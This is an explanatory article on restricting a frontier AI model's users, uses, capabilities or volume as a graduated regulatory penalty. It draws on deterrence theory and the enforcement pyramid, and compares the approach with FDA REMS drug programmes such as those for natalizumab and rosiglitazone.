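# Graduated restriction of deployment as an enforcement tool for frontier AI

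## What does it mean to restrict a model's deployment as a penalty?

Graduated restriction of deployment is a way to enforce safety rules on companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. When a developer breaks a rule, the regulator leaves its model on the market but limits who may use it, what they may use it for, what it can do or how widely it can spread. The regulator tightens or lifts these restrictions as the developer's conduct changes. Regulators have put comparable limits on drugs, driverless cars, a bank and an aircraft maker, though not always as punishment.

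A scope restriction is a binding limit on a model's users, uses, capabilities or volume of use that leaves the rest of its deployment lawful. It is a middle option between doing nothing and revocation, which withdraws permission to offer the model at all. Suppose a developer concealed a serious safety incident that it had a legal duty to report. Millions of people use its model, and other companies have built products on it, some of them for hospitals or the energy sector. Revocation would hurt all of these customers as well as the developer. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) warn in *Deployment Corrections*, a study of what developers should do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release, that a shutdown can break customers' applications and in some industries may lead to deaths. Doing nothing would spare the customers, but the duty to report would then mean very little.

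### Four ways to narrow a deployment

The four dimensions in that definition follow the taxonomy of O'Brien and colleagues, which has shutdown as a fifth category. They wrote for developers managing an incident and did not propose the tools as penalties.

A limit on users restricts who can use a model. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the US government who they were, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Such limits depend on verified access, in which the developer checks a user's identity or purpose before granting access, and on somebody defining the permitted group. The US government works with developers to choose trusted partners but has no public criteria for who counts as one. The Federation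 of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this lack of criteria because it prevents anyone from properly assessing whether a company qualifies.

A limit on uses lets customers keep access to a model but forbids them from using it for certain purposes. For example, a regulator might bar a model from applications where a failure could cause serious harm, such as self-driving cars, but still let a carmaker use it to draft manuals. O'Brien and colleagues think such limits require know-your-customer procedures, in which a supplier checks who its customers are and what they do, because the text of a request often does not reveal its purpose.

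A limit on capabilities reduces what the model itself does. A developer might filter out anything that looks like malware or a viral genome sequence, typically with a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks requests or outputs in a restricted category. The developer could also withdraw customers' ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), or stop the model from setting itself new goals and pursuing them.

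Volume is the least familiar dimension of restriction. A developer can cap the number of prompts a model accepts per hour, the number of applications built on it, or its total number of end users. Capping users at the current number lets existing customers keep their full access but prevents the developer from adding new ones.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a fictional case of this sort. A company raises its hourly prompt limit, and agents running on its model are then used in a campaign to destabilise a small country and in the theft of trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit, exempts emergency services and energy firms on a list it had prepared beforehand, and lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking. The case has most of the elements of a graduated restriction, including exemptions and a way to lift the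 limit, but people outside the company did the harm and the company had broken no rule.

Developers can combine these tools, for example by letting outside auditors continue to fine-tune a model after everyone else has lost that ability. The four dimensions do not form a single scale from mild to severe. A freeze on new accounts could cripple a fast-growing developer but barely affect one whose market is already full, so a regulator that wants to tighten restrictions has to decide which dimension to tighten. Some limits also affect people who had nothing to do with the breach. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of unsolved technical questions, notes that corrections which modify the underlying model conflict with researchers' need for stable versions when they try to reproduce a result.

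### Condition, protective measure or penalty

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 shows how easy it is to lose sight of the reason for a limit. OpenAI said that it had restricted the launch at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI had agreed to the request, so the limit was not formally binding. The Center for American Progress doubts that the company had much choice, since two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had applied export controls to two models from its competitor Anthropic. In its account, the Center mentions no breach of any rule by OpenAI.

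Now keep the limit the same, a model open only to vetted partners, and change the reason for it.

If the law required approval before release and the regulator approved the model for vetted partners only, that restriction would be a condition set at approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can do something similar by requiring a safety programme for a risky drug, called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). Because the developer is asking for permission, it normally has to show that wider access would be safe.

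Suppose testers discover that a model already on general release can break into widely used hospital software. The regulator cuts access back to vetted partners until the developer has dealt with the problem. This is a protective measure, a limit imposed because a product is risky, whether or not anyone broke a rule. The regulator has to show danger but not fault, so a careful developer can end up under such a limit through bad luck.

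Suppose a model is no more dangerous than its competitors, but its developer concealed an incident it had a duty to report. Restricting the model's deployment would then be a penalty, a burden imposed on a firm for breaking a duty and meant to deter or correct such conduct. The regulator has to prove that the duty existed and that the developer broke it. The developer should have a chance to answer the charge, which takes time that a regulator facing an urgent danger may not have.

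What is fair also depends on the reason for the restriction. A regulator that restricts a model because of a dangerous ability should restrict every model with that ability, whoever built it, since exempting one company's model would be arbitrary. If the restriction is a penalty for a breach, it should apply only to the offender, and its severity should bear some relation to the offence.

Confusing penalties with limits based on a model's danger does the most damage to deterrence. A limit that depends only on danger gives a developer little reason to obey its other duties. It may even give developers a reason to hide dangerous capabilities, because a developer that reports one promptly is restricted sooner than one that hides it. A penalty for concealment counters that incentive, but only if developers can tell that concealment caused the penalty.

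The reason for a limit also determines what the developer must show before the regulator lifts it. For the hospital flaw, the developer would show that the model no longer finds or exploits it. For the concealed incident, it would show that its reporting now works. If the order doesn't distinguish the risk from the breach, a developer could repair its model completely and stay restricted without knowing why. Some overlap is hard to avoid in practice, because a company that hid one incident has given the regulator grounds to doubt its other safety claims, which makes the breach itself evidence of risk. The regulator can at least state in the order which reason applies to each part of the limit.

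### How frontier models reach users

Whether any of these limits takes effect depends on how the model reaches its users. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the general-purpose models covered by the EU's AI Act list routes to market from web chatbots to physical copies. These routes give a regulator quite different points of control.

The simplest deployment route is the developer's own website or app. The developer runs the model on computers it controls, holds the user accounts, and can change what the model does for all users at once, so an order to one company covers the whole route.

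Many other users reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive answers. The developer can cut off or slow down the companies that connect this way, but it knows much less about their users. O'Brien and colleagues describe those users as harder to identify without know-your-customer checks and an agreement to share data. A cap on volume works well for API access, but a ban on a particular group of people may not.

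Cloud companies also resell access to models through their own platforms, under their own contracts with customers. An order that binds only the developer could leave those customers with access, so the regulator may need to bind the reseller too. The developer has even less control when it copies a model onto a customer's own machines. O'Brien and colleagues therefore urge developers to take care wherever a partner has access to the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

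Open-weight models are hard to restrict because anyone can download their parameters and run them outside the developer's control. *Deployment Corrections* excludes these models because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable against them. A regulator can act before the release or order hosting sites to take the files down, but it cannot recall copies that people already have.

A company's staff may also use a model internally, to write code or help with research, before any customer sees it. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include internal use only when the work is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights. A limit on outside customers leaves other internal use unrestricted, so a developer barred from selling its best model could still use it to build the next one.

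### Withdrawal without a licence

Most jurisdictions do not license frontier models, so they have no approval to revoke. In the European Union, the developer of a model that reaches the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026, but the duties do not create a permit that it could withdraw. In the United States, President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, states that its section on frontier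 models authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

For a frontier model, then, revocation usually means ordering the developer to withdraw something it never needed permission to sell, and the regulator has to find a law that allows such an order. American practice has been less clear than the text of the executive order. Ten days after Trump signed it, the export controls on Anthropic's models made them unavailable to the public. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing, as does ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*. In October the government had still not published its framework, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

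Some people want deployment to depend on prior review. Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI* that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton favours an FDA-style approval system. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that developers submit models for review up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of US deployment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes the plan and objects that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models.

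The most developed case for drug-style approval is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts and recommends requiring approval before release, shifting the burden of proof to developers. It concedes that compliance would be costly, that the FDA's method suits products with narrow purposes, and that regulators might rely too heavily on industry expertise. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, are more doubtful. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. This works for drugs because a drug's molecule doesn't change, and because regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it will. An AI model changes whenever someone fine-tunes it or builds new software around it, so it is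 unclear what the regulator has approved and whether evidence about one version holds for the next. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of its worst harms. Regulators also see far less of AI developers than of banks, which more than 60,000 government examiners monitored in 2022, and developers may train models in secret or abroad. Carpenter and Ezell do not call approval impossible, and they note that the drug regime took most of a century to develop.

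Even an effective pre-release approval process would not settle how to respond to misconduct after release. The experts convened for the AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* judged that the FDA has the most power before a drug reaches the market, when the company most wants something from it, and that its ability to act drops significantly afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to conduct follow-up studies.

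## Why might a regulator want a step between revocation and inaction?

A regulator's power to ruin a company influences the company's behavior only if the company expects the regulator to use it. The argument for an intermediate penalty starts from this point, and most of it comes from work on crime and corporate punishment that is decades older than frontier AI.

### Probability and severity

The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as an ordinary choice, which people make when it promises them more than the alternatives. Let Y be the income from an offence, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of conviction, and U the value (or utility) that the offender places on an outcome. The expected utility of the offence is then

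EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Raising either the probability p or the punishment f lowers this sum and so should reduce the number of offences. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, a breach is profitable if Y is greater than p × f, so doubling the probability deters exactly as much as doubling the punishment. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly think probability matters more, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained why.

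The probability that a breach is penalized, p, depends on whether the regulator discovers the breach, can prove it, and is willing to impose the penalty. A regulator whose only penalty is drastic may discover and prove a breach but be unwilling to penalize it.

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, argues against saving money on enforcement by punishing rarely and very harshly. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to an expected punishment of $100, and the state can often raise the fine at little extra cost, so it could convict fewer offenders and keep the expected punishment the same. But offenders also choose how serious an offence to commit. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. That punishment lacks what Stigler calls marginal deterrence, the extra penalty that discourages an offender from doing something worse. Suppose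 a law revoked a model's deployment whenever its developer filed an incident report late. A developer that had already missed the deadline would have nothing more to lose by hiding the incident altogether.

### Penalties too harsh to impose

The legal scholar Coffee (1981) pointed out in *No Soul to Damn* that a company cannot pay more than it has. Take a company worth $10 million that can gain $1 million from a crime with an 8% chance of detection. Only a fine above $12.5 million would deter it, which is more than it could pay. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. The biggest AI developers can probably afford most fines, so another problem Coffee raised matters more for them, which is that the people who decide on heavy penalties often decline to impose them.

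Judges and regulators decline to impose heavy penalties because those penalties also harm bystanders. A large fine hurts shareholders first, then creditors, then workers who lose their jobs, and it may raise prices for consumers. In the electrical-equipment price-fixing case of the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550, and General Electric's came to less than 0.3% of its net profit for the year. Coffee imagines a judge who proposes a $25 million fine and then hears from unions, newspapers and members of Congress about the plants that will close. He also cites real cases involving regulators, including one in which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission could have sought $1 million from a maker of cribs in which several infants had strangled. It settled for $175,000, apparently because the majority wanted the company to start advertising the defect and giving away repair kits without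 delay.

A frontier developer with hospitals among its customers could make the same plea more convincingly. Coffee, though, proposed an "equity fine" rather than a restriction on what the company could sell. The company would pay the fine by issuing new shares to a fund for crime victims, so that shareholders bore the cost instead of workers. A scope restriction spares most of the customers that revocation would affect, but an equity fine spares more, so a regulator would need some other reason to choose the restriction over the fine.

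Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, found the same problem among regulators whose only effective power is to suspend or withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that a regulator can do it only for the most extraordinary offences. Broadcasters know this, and a very strict law ends up weakly enforced. The book gives the example of a law with only two penalties for five offences of rising seriousness, A to E. The public considers these penalties right for C and D. Offences A and B go unpunished because both penalties are too harsh for them, while a bold firm may find E worth committing because both are too lenient.

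An enforcement pyramid gives a regulator a series of steps between inaction and revocation. The regulator starts with persuasion and, if the firm still does not comply, moves to a warning letter, then to civil fines, criminal prosecution, a temporary suspension or shutdown, and finally revocation. It follows a tit-for-tat strategy, getting tougher when the firm resists and easing off when the firm cooperates. Most cases should end at persuasion, the wide base of the pyramid. Firms that expect to negotiate often put off complying even when compliance would be cheap, because delay postpones the cost and may win concessions. Escalation removes that incentive by attaching a heavier penalty to each refusal. A scope restriction would fit somewhere between a fine and a suspension.

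Ayres and Braithwaite would keep revocation as the harshest penalty because they think regulators can rely more on persuasion when they hold a severe penalty in reserve. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite adds that regulators also need "crucially, a hierarchy of lesser sanctions". The evidence that a severe penalty makes persuasion more effective is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian agencies identified a group, the "benign big guns", that rarely or never used their enormous powers, such as closing down broadcasters or halting production on oil rigs. The threat of these powers may have made firms obey, but firms may equally have ignored it as empty. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data cannot be used to measure how well the agencies achieved their goals.

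### An invented example

The numbers below are invented, for a case where the regulator detects every breach and the firm cares only about its average gain or loss. A breach gains the firm $200 million, and each row shows what the firm would face if that penalty were the only one.

| Penalty | Cost to the firm | Share of breaches after which the regulator imposes it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
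| Revocation | $20 billion | 0.5% | $100 million |
| Restriction | $1 billion | 40% | $400 million |

If revocation is the only threat, the firm breaks the rule because it gains $100 million on average by doing so. It complies if the only threat is restriction, because breaking the rule would then lose it $200 million on average. Restriction deters the firm despite costing it a twentieth as much as revocation, because the regulator is eighty times as likely to impose it.

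Fairly small changes would reverse this result. Revocation would deter on its own if the regulator imposed it after more than 1% of breaches. The restriction would fail to deter if the regulator imposed it after fewer than 20% of breaches, if it cost the firm less than $500 million, or if the breach were worth more than $400 million.

Assuming perfect detection makes both penalties look more effective than they would be. If the regulator discovers only a quarter of breaches, the expected cost of the restriction falls to $100 million and the firm breaks the rule. Coffee thought most corporate crimes were easy to conceal. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that frontier AI regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They also expect broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, to cost more to enforce than specific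 rules. A developer accused of breaking a vague duty can more easily argue that it did nothing wrong, which lowers the chance of any penalty.

Whether revocation deters a company also depends on its attitude to risk. A company that dreads ruin may regard a 0.5% chance of losing $20 billion as far worse than a certain loss of $100 million, and if it weighs that threat at more than twice its expected cost, revocation deters it after all. Coffee, however, cites experiments in which businesspeople took bigger risks in small groups than alone. He also doubts that the company's interest always decides the matter, since a manager with a 50% chance of being fired for missing a profit target may break the law even when the risk is a bad one for the company.

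A middle step could weaken deterrence if the regulator restricts some firms that would otherwise have lost permission to operate. This hardly matters in the example, because revocation contributed only $100 million of expected cost. But suppose the regulator used to revoke after 2% of breaches, for an expected cost of $400 million, which was enough to deter. Once it can restrict, it stops revoking and restricts after 15% of breaches instead. The expected cost drops to $150 million and the breach becomes profitable. With these figures, replacing each percentage point of revocation takes twenty points of restriction. A middle step therefore helps most where regulators almost never revoke, and it can do harm where they sometimes do.

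### Stopping the dangerous use

A $1 billion fine, imposed equally often, would deter the firm in the example just as well as the restriction would, but a restriction can stop harmful use sooner. Suppose a developer skipped a required test and its model can help users break into hospital software. A restriction can block that use immediately, whereas a fine leaves the model able to do this until the developer fixes it.

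Restricting the scope of a deployment is a form of what criminologists call incapacitation, which takes away an offender's ability to do harm, whatever the offender's incentives. Ayres and Braithwaite want some sanctions of this kind because the law has to deal with irrational firms as well as calculating ones. Braithwaite (1981) argued in *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct* that incapacitation has considerable force against corporate crime, though it was by then largely discredited as a way to control common crime. Incapacitation is the main advantage of a scope restriction over Coffee's equity fine, which would leave the product unchanged.

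The restriction that best protects the public may be a poor deterrent. Blocking a dangerous capability that few customers pay for costs the developer little, while a freeze on new customers could cost it far more and still leave every existing user free to misuse the model. If the breach was only the concealment of an incident, there may be no specific use to stop, so the restriction has to be justified by deterrence. A regulator could respond to a dangerous breach by blocking the capability until the developer has repaired it and adding a fine or a separate limit as a penalty.

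### Tests of responsive regulation

*Consequences of Tit‑for‑Tat Enforcement* calls Ayres and Braithwaite's model arguably the most influential account of enforcement in recent years, but few studies have tested it directly. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked firms how they and a regulator had reacted to each other during an investigation. They tested two versions of the theory, one based on tit for tat and the other on restorative justice, which emphasises dialogue and repairing harm. They found little evidence that regulators were using tit for tat. Where regulators did use it, a small amount of evidence linked it to better behaviour, but not to better attitudes. Restorative treatment showed clearer effects on attitudes, but none on behaviour.

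*The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) used part of a larger survey, answered by 999 large Australian businesses between mid-2004 and mid-2005, to study opinions of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. Its former chair, Allan Fels, had publicised its cases so aggressively that business critics accused him of running trials by media. Fear of the commission had some influence on how firms managed compliance. The minority of firms that saw the commission as both strong and fair had better attitudes to compliance and managed it better. A company's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator.

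This is modest support for the theory. The firms described themselves at a single point in time, and a well-run company might both comply more and get on better with its regulator. The commission also used court cases, fines and publicity, so the survey is weak evidence about limits on what a company may sell. Another article by the same researchers, *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, questions the belief that firms respond to penalties by calculation and that higher penalties therefore automatically produce more compliance. The worked example also relies on that belief.

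Braithwaite is more confident. His web page on responsive regulation lists later publications as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence by Schell-Busey and colleagues. But he is one of the theory's inventors, and a general review of deterrence is only indirect evidence on whether regulators should escalate one step at a time.

The legal scholars Baldwin and Black wrote the best-known critique of the pyramid, *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). They consider the pyramid a real advance but think it leaves out much of a regulator's work. They drew on 50 interviews with staff at Britain's environment department, whose responsibilities included fisheries. Inspectors there could check only a very small proportion of vessels and landings, and nobody could determine how many breaches they missed. Escalating penalties are of little use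 to a regulator that cannot find the offenders.

Baldwin and Black also doubt that firms always respond to what the regulator does. An industry's culture or competition may influence them far more, in which case starting with persuasion wastes time. They suggest that where analysis takes few resources, regulators should work out what kind of firm is causing the problem and start at the level that suits it. Moving back down the pyramid is also difficult, because punishment can damage the relationship on which persuasion depends. These criticisms seem to apply strongly to frontier developers, which compete hard to release models first. But there are few of them, so a regulator could study each one closely, which fisheries inspectors could never do with every boat.

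### Harm that cannot be undone

Step-by-step escalation assumes the regulator will have another chance to act. It suits late reports and skipped tests, which a firm may repeat and then correct, but not a single irreversible catastrophe. If a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, a warning letter comes too late. Baldwin and Black make the general point that a regulator controlling potentially catastrophic risks may have to go straight to the higher levels of enforcement.

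A regulator could invert the enforcement pyramid by starting with strict enforcement and relaxing it later. *Responsive regulation (3)* (Regulatory Frontlines, 2020) describes regulators who enforced new energy-efficiency requirements strictly at first and became more flexible once they knew how firms behaved and whether they were willing to comply. A new AI regulator would also know little about the firms it oversees, so it could begin the same way. Inefficient buildings don't pose catastrophic risks, though, so the case shows only that regulators can work in this order.

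Regulators should not rely on penalties to prevent catastrophes. A penalty cannot deter a developer that sincerely but wrongly believes its model is safe, and the harm could exceed what the developer can pay. When there is good evidence that a model could cause irreversible harm, the regulator should restrict or withdraw it at once as a protective measure. Penalties can then support the duties that help to reveal such dangers early, such as testing models and reporting incidents. Even for breaches of these ordinary duties, the regulator needs the freedom to skip steps in the graduated scale, since hiding even one incident could remove the warning that would have prevented a disaster.

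### Firms that pay and regulators that stop

A developer may breach the rules and accept the restriction if the restriction is predictable and the breach is worth more. To prevent this, Stigler says, expected penalties must rise with the offender's expected gains. He also gives a reason to punish repeat offences more heavily. A first offence may be almost an accident, but each further one lets the state estimate more accurately how inclined the offender is to offend.

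A restriction is harder to price than a fine because its cost grows until the regulator lifts it. This gives the developer a reason to repair the fault quickly, but it can also make the penalty too small to deter a breach. Suppose the $1 billion restriction in the example costs the firm $100 million a month for ten months. If the regulator lifts it as soon as the fault is gone, a firm that finishes the repair in one month loses $100 million and keeps its $200 million gain. At a 40% chance of restriction, the breach is unprofitable on average only if the restriction lasts more than five months. So unless repairs are slow, the regulator needs a minimum term or an additional fine.

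Regulators may also impose the mild penalty and never go further. Nielsen and Parker's finding that tit for tat seldom happens gives some reason to expect this, although California did move from a smaller limit on the driverless-car company Cruise to a suspension. Ayres and Braithwaite worried that regulators would grow too close to industry, and they wanted citizens' groups to take part in enforcement as a safeguard. Such safeguards are easy to lose when people reduce responsive regulation largely to the pyramid, a tendency Mascini (2013) criticizes in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*

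Legislators could instead make escalation automatic, so that a second breach of the same duty always brought a heavier restriction. Ayres and Braithwaite compare mandatory punishment to an army that burns the bridges behind it to show that it will not retreat. But mandatory punishment makes regulation less flexible and more adversarial, and officials can still find ways to avoid a step they consider excessive. Ayres and Braithwaite note that many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers where the law requires a prison sentence. Automatic steps for AI developers would have to be mild enough for officials to apply them, yet severe enough that a developer would rather comply.

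## How do REMS restrictions on drugs work, and are they penalties?

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for a risky drug, under section 505-1 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The strictest programmes keep the drug on the market but limit which doctors may prescribe it, which pharmacies may supply it and which patients may receive it. These are scope restrictions but not penalties, because the FDA imposes them when a drug is dangerous, even if its sponsor (the company responsible for the drug) has obeyed every rule. Sponsors that break a REMS face penalties under separate provisions, mainly fines.

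### How the FDA imposes a REMS

The FDA can require a REMS when it approves a drug if it decides that one is needed for the drug's benefits to outweigh its risks. The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* requires the agency to consider how many people are likely to take the drug and for how long, how serious their disease is, how much the drug is expected to help, how serious its side effects are, and whether its active ingredient is new. It does not list the sponsor's record of obeying the law among these factors.

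To require a REMS for a drug already on sale, the FDA also needs new safety information, which can come from a clinical trial, reports of side effects or published research. The sponsor then normally has 120 days to propose a REMS. In both cases the sponsor drafts the REMS and the FDA reviews it. Only officials senior enough to approve a drug may decide that a REMS is necessary.

Some programmes only inform patients through leaflets or doctors through letters. Elements to assure safe use (ETASU) are much stricter. The FDA may require them only for an effective drug that it would otherwise have to reject or withdraw. If it first approved the drug without them, it must also find that milder measures are not enough. ETASU are therefore a legal alternative to keeping a drug off the market, so a sponsor that objects to them has to consider that it may otherwise be unable to sell the drug.

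The statute also limits the FDA's use of ETASU. They must be proportionate to a specific serious risk named on the drug's label. They must not unduly burden patients' access to the drug, especially for patients who are gravely ill or live in rural areas, and they should fit the systems that pharmacies and hospitals already use. Within 30 days of imposing them, the FDA must publicly explain how they will reduce the risk.

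A sponsor that disagrees with the terms of a REMS imposed after approval can take the dispute to the Drug Safety Oversight Board, a panel of scientists and health practitioners employed by the federal government. The board meets at least monthly and must make its recommendation within five days of hearing the case. It can review the individual requirements but not the FDA's decision that the drug needs a REMS. An approved REMS stays in force during the dispute.

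### The six types of ETASU

The statute lists six kinds of requirement, and many programmes combine several of them.

| What the FDA may require | Example |
|---|---|
| Training, experience or certification for prescribers | Doctors must be certified to prescribe lenalidomide, a cancer drug that can cause birth defects |
| Certification for those who dispense the drug | Only certified pharmacies supply sodium oxybate, a narcolepsy drug that can suppress breathing |
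| Dispensing only in certain settings | Clinics with access to emergency care give a long-acting olanzapine injection for schizophrenia, which can cause sudden heavy sedation |
| Evidence of safe-use conditions | Patients who could become pregnant need a negative pregnancy test before a pharmacy dispenses thalidomide |
| Monitoring of each patient | Doctors re-examine patients on natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, three and six months after the first infusion and regularly after that |
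| Enrolment of each patient in a registry | Clinics enrol outpatients who take esketamine, a nasal spray for depression |

The sponsor runs the programme, but other people carry out most of it. The FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS* describes the parts played by patients, health care providers, pharmacists and the places that dispense or administer the drug. If a programme requires pharmacies to be certified or patients to have a test result, the FDA can require the sponsor to take reasonable steps to monitor and improve compliance. Sponsors of similar drugs sometimes share a programme. The FDA's 2012 list, *Approved Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)*, includes three shared systems, one of them for the acne drug isotretinoin.

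### How a programme changes and ends

Sponsors must assess a REMS after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, reporting how far it meets each of its goals. They can propose changes at any time if they give reasons. The FDA can also demand changes to keep the drug's benefits greater than its risks or to reduce the burden on the health care system. It generally has 180 days to act on a sponsor's proposal, or 60 days if the change is minor.

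In November 2026, for example, the FDA told the makers of thalidomide, lenalidomide and pomalidomide to loosen their REMS programmes. OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reports that some patients will be able to take pregnancy tests at home, and that patients will no longer complete a survey before starting treatment. The tests will be as frequent as before, and pharmacies will still need a negative result before dispensing. The FDA had already allowed the same flexibility for iberdomide, a related drug it approved in August. The FDA said it made the change to reduce the burden while keeping use safe, and the makers did not have to earn it through good conduct.

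The FDA may also remove all or part of a REMS when the extra measures are no longer necessary. It removed the pregnancy requirements for endothelin receptor antagonists, a class of drugs used mainly for high blood pressure in the lungs. The drugs still pose a danger to a fetus, and the FDA still tells doctors to rule out pregnancy before treatment, but it concluded that doctors and patients could manage the danger without the programme.

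The FDA has approved more than 300 REMS programmes and over 700 modifications since 2008, according to its *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Public Dashboard*. RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported a talk in which an FDA official used agency data to show that 67 of the 312 programmes were active.

Almost four in five programmes had therefore ended, but this figure overstates how easily strict limits are lifted, because many early programmes consisted of little more than a patient leaflet. The FDA ended a lot of them after deciding in 2011 that most leaflets did not need a REMS. In late 2014, 36 of about 75 active programmes still only provided information, according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an article explaining the FDA's perspective to physicians. The other 39 had ETASU. According to an FDA poster, 26 programmes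 were still active in September 2022 at least seven years after their approval.

### Restriction in place of withdrawal

Regulators used limits of this kind before the 2007 law. Alosetron, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome in women, went on sale in the United States in early 2000. Some patients developed ischaemic colitis, in which the bowel loses part of its blood supply, others had severe complications of constipation, and several died. The manufacturer withdrew the drug that November, but many patients said nothing else had helped them and campaigned for its return.

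In 2002 the FDA allowed alosetron back on the market, but only for women with severe symptoms whom other treatments had failed. Doctors had to attest that they were qualified to prescribe it, and patients had to sign an agreement about the risks. In later surveillance, there was roughly one case of ischaemic colitis per 1,000 patient-years of use. This was rare enough for the FDA to keep the drug available and, in 2016, to relax the programme. Total harm almost certainly fell because far fewer people took the drug than before, but that does not show that it became safer for each woman who took it.

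Natalizumab had a similar history. Its makers suspended sales in February 2005, three months after approval, because patients in trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables. But the drug was also unusually good at preventing relapses of multiple sclerosis, and in June 2006 the FDA allowed it back on the market under a programme that registered every prescriber, infusion centre and patient in the United States. Before each infusion, a nurse had to ask the patient about new symptoms.

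Nearly 100,000 people worldwide had taken natalizumab by early 2012, and 212 of them had developed PML, or about 2.1 per 1,000. The early trials had suggested a risk of about 1 per 1,000 over a year and a half. So the restrictions brought back a valuable drug without eliminating its worst side effect. But doctors learned much more about who was in danger. The risk was below 0.1 per 1,000 for patients without antibodies to the virus that causes PML, and about 11 per 1,000 for those with antibodies, long treatment and earlier use of immune-suppressing drugs. A blood test for the antibodies, which the FDA cleared in 2012, helped doctors assess each patient's risk. The FDA still kept the programme, and when it approved a close copy of natalizumab in 2023, it required a REMS for that drug too.

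Both drugs came under the new law automatically. FDA (2008) announced that certain drugs with existing safety programmes would count as having a REMS, and gave their sponsors until September 21, 2008 to submit formal proposals.

European and American regulators responded differently to the same evidence about the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. A 2007 pooled analysis of trials had linked it to 43% higher odds of a heart attack. On September 23, 2010, the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending the drug, while the FDA restricted it to existing users and to patients who could not control their diabetes with other medicines. From November 2011, Americans could get it only through certified mail-order pharmacies, and the number of users fell to a few thousand. American doctors had begun to abandon rosiglitazone in 2007, so the restriction explains only part of the decline.

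Independent researchers then re-examined a large trial and did not find the higher risk of heart attack. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 and ended the REMS in 2015. If the reanalysis is right, the restrictions prevented few or no heart attacks. They were still easier to reverse than Europe's withdrawal of the drug, which never returned to the market there. But lifting the restrictions did not restore sales in the United States, because by then doctors had other drugs and years of warnings had damaged rosiglitazone's reputation.

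The FDA can also narrow a drug's use without a REMS, as it did in 2025 with Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. In July the FDA asked the maker, Sarepta, to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused at first but paused shipments a few days later. Within a week of the pause, the FDA allowed shipments to resume for patients who could walk, and in November it approved a new label that limited the treatment to them.

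The label is a weaker limit than ETASU because American doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug to patients the label does not cover. But insurers often refuse to pay for such use, and a dose of Elevidys costs about $3.2 million. As with the other three drugs, the FDA acted on evidence of danger and did not first have to show that the company had broken a rule.

### What happens to sponsors that break a REMS

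The penalty provisions after *Injunction proceedings* in the U.S. Code allow the FDA to fine a sponsor up to $250,000 for each REMS violation, and up to $1 million for all the violations in one proceeding. If a violation continues after written notice, the fine is $250,000 for the first 30 days and doubles every 30 days until it reaches $1 million per period. The total cannot exceed $10 million. The sponsor is entitled to a hearing, and the FDA must consider any efforts the sponsor is making to correct the violation.

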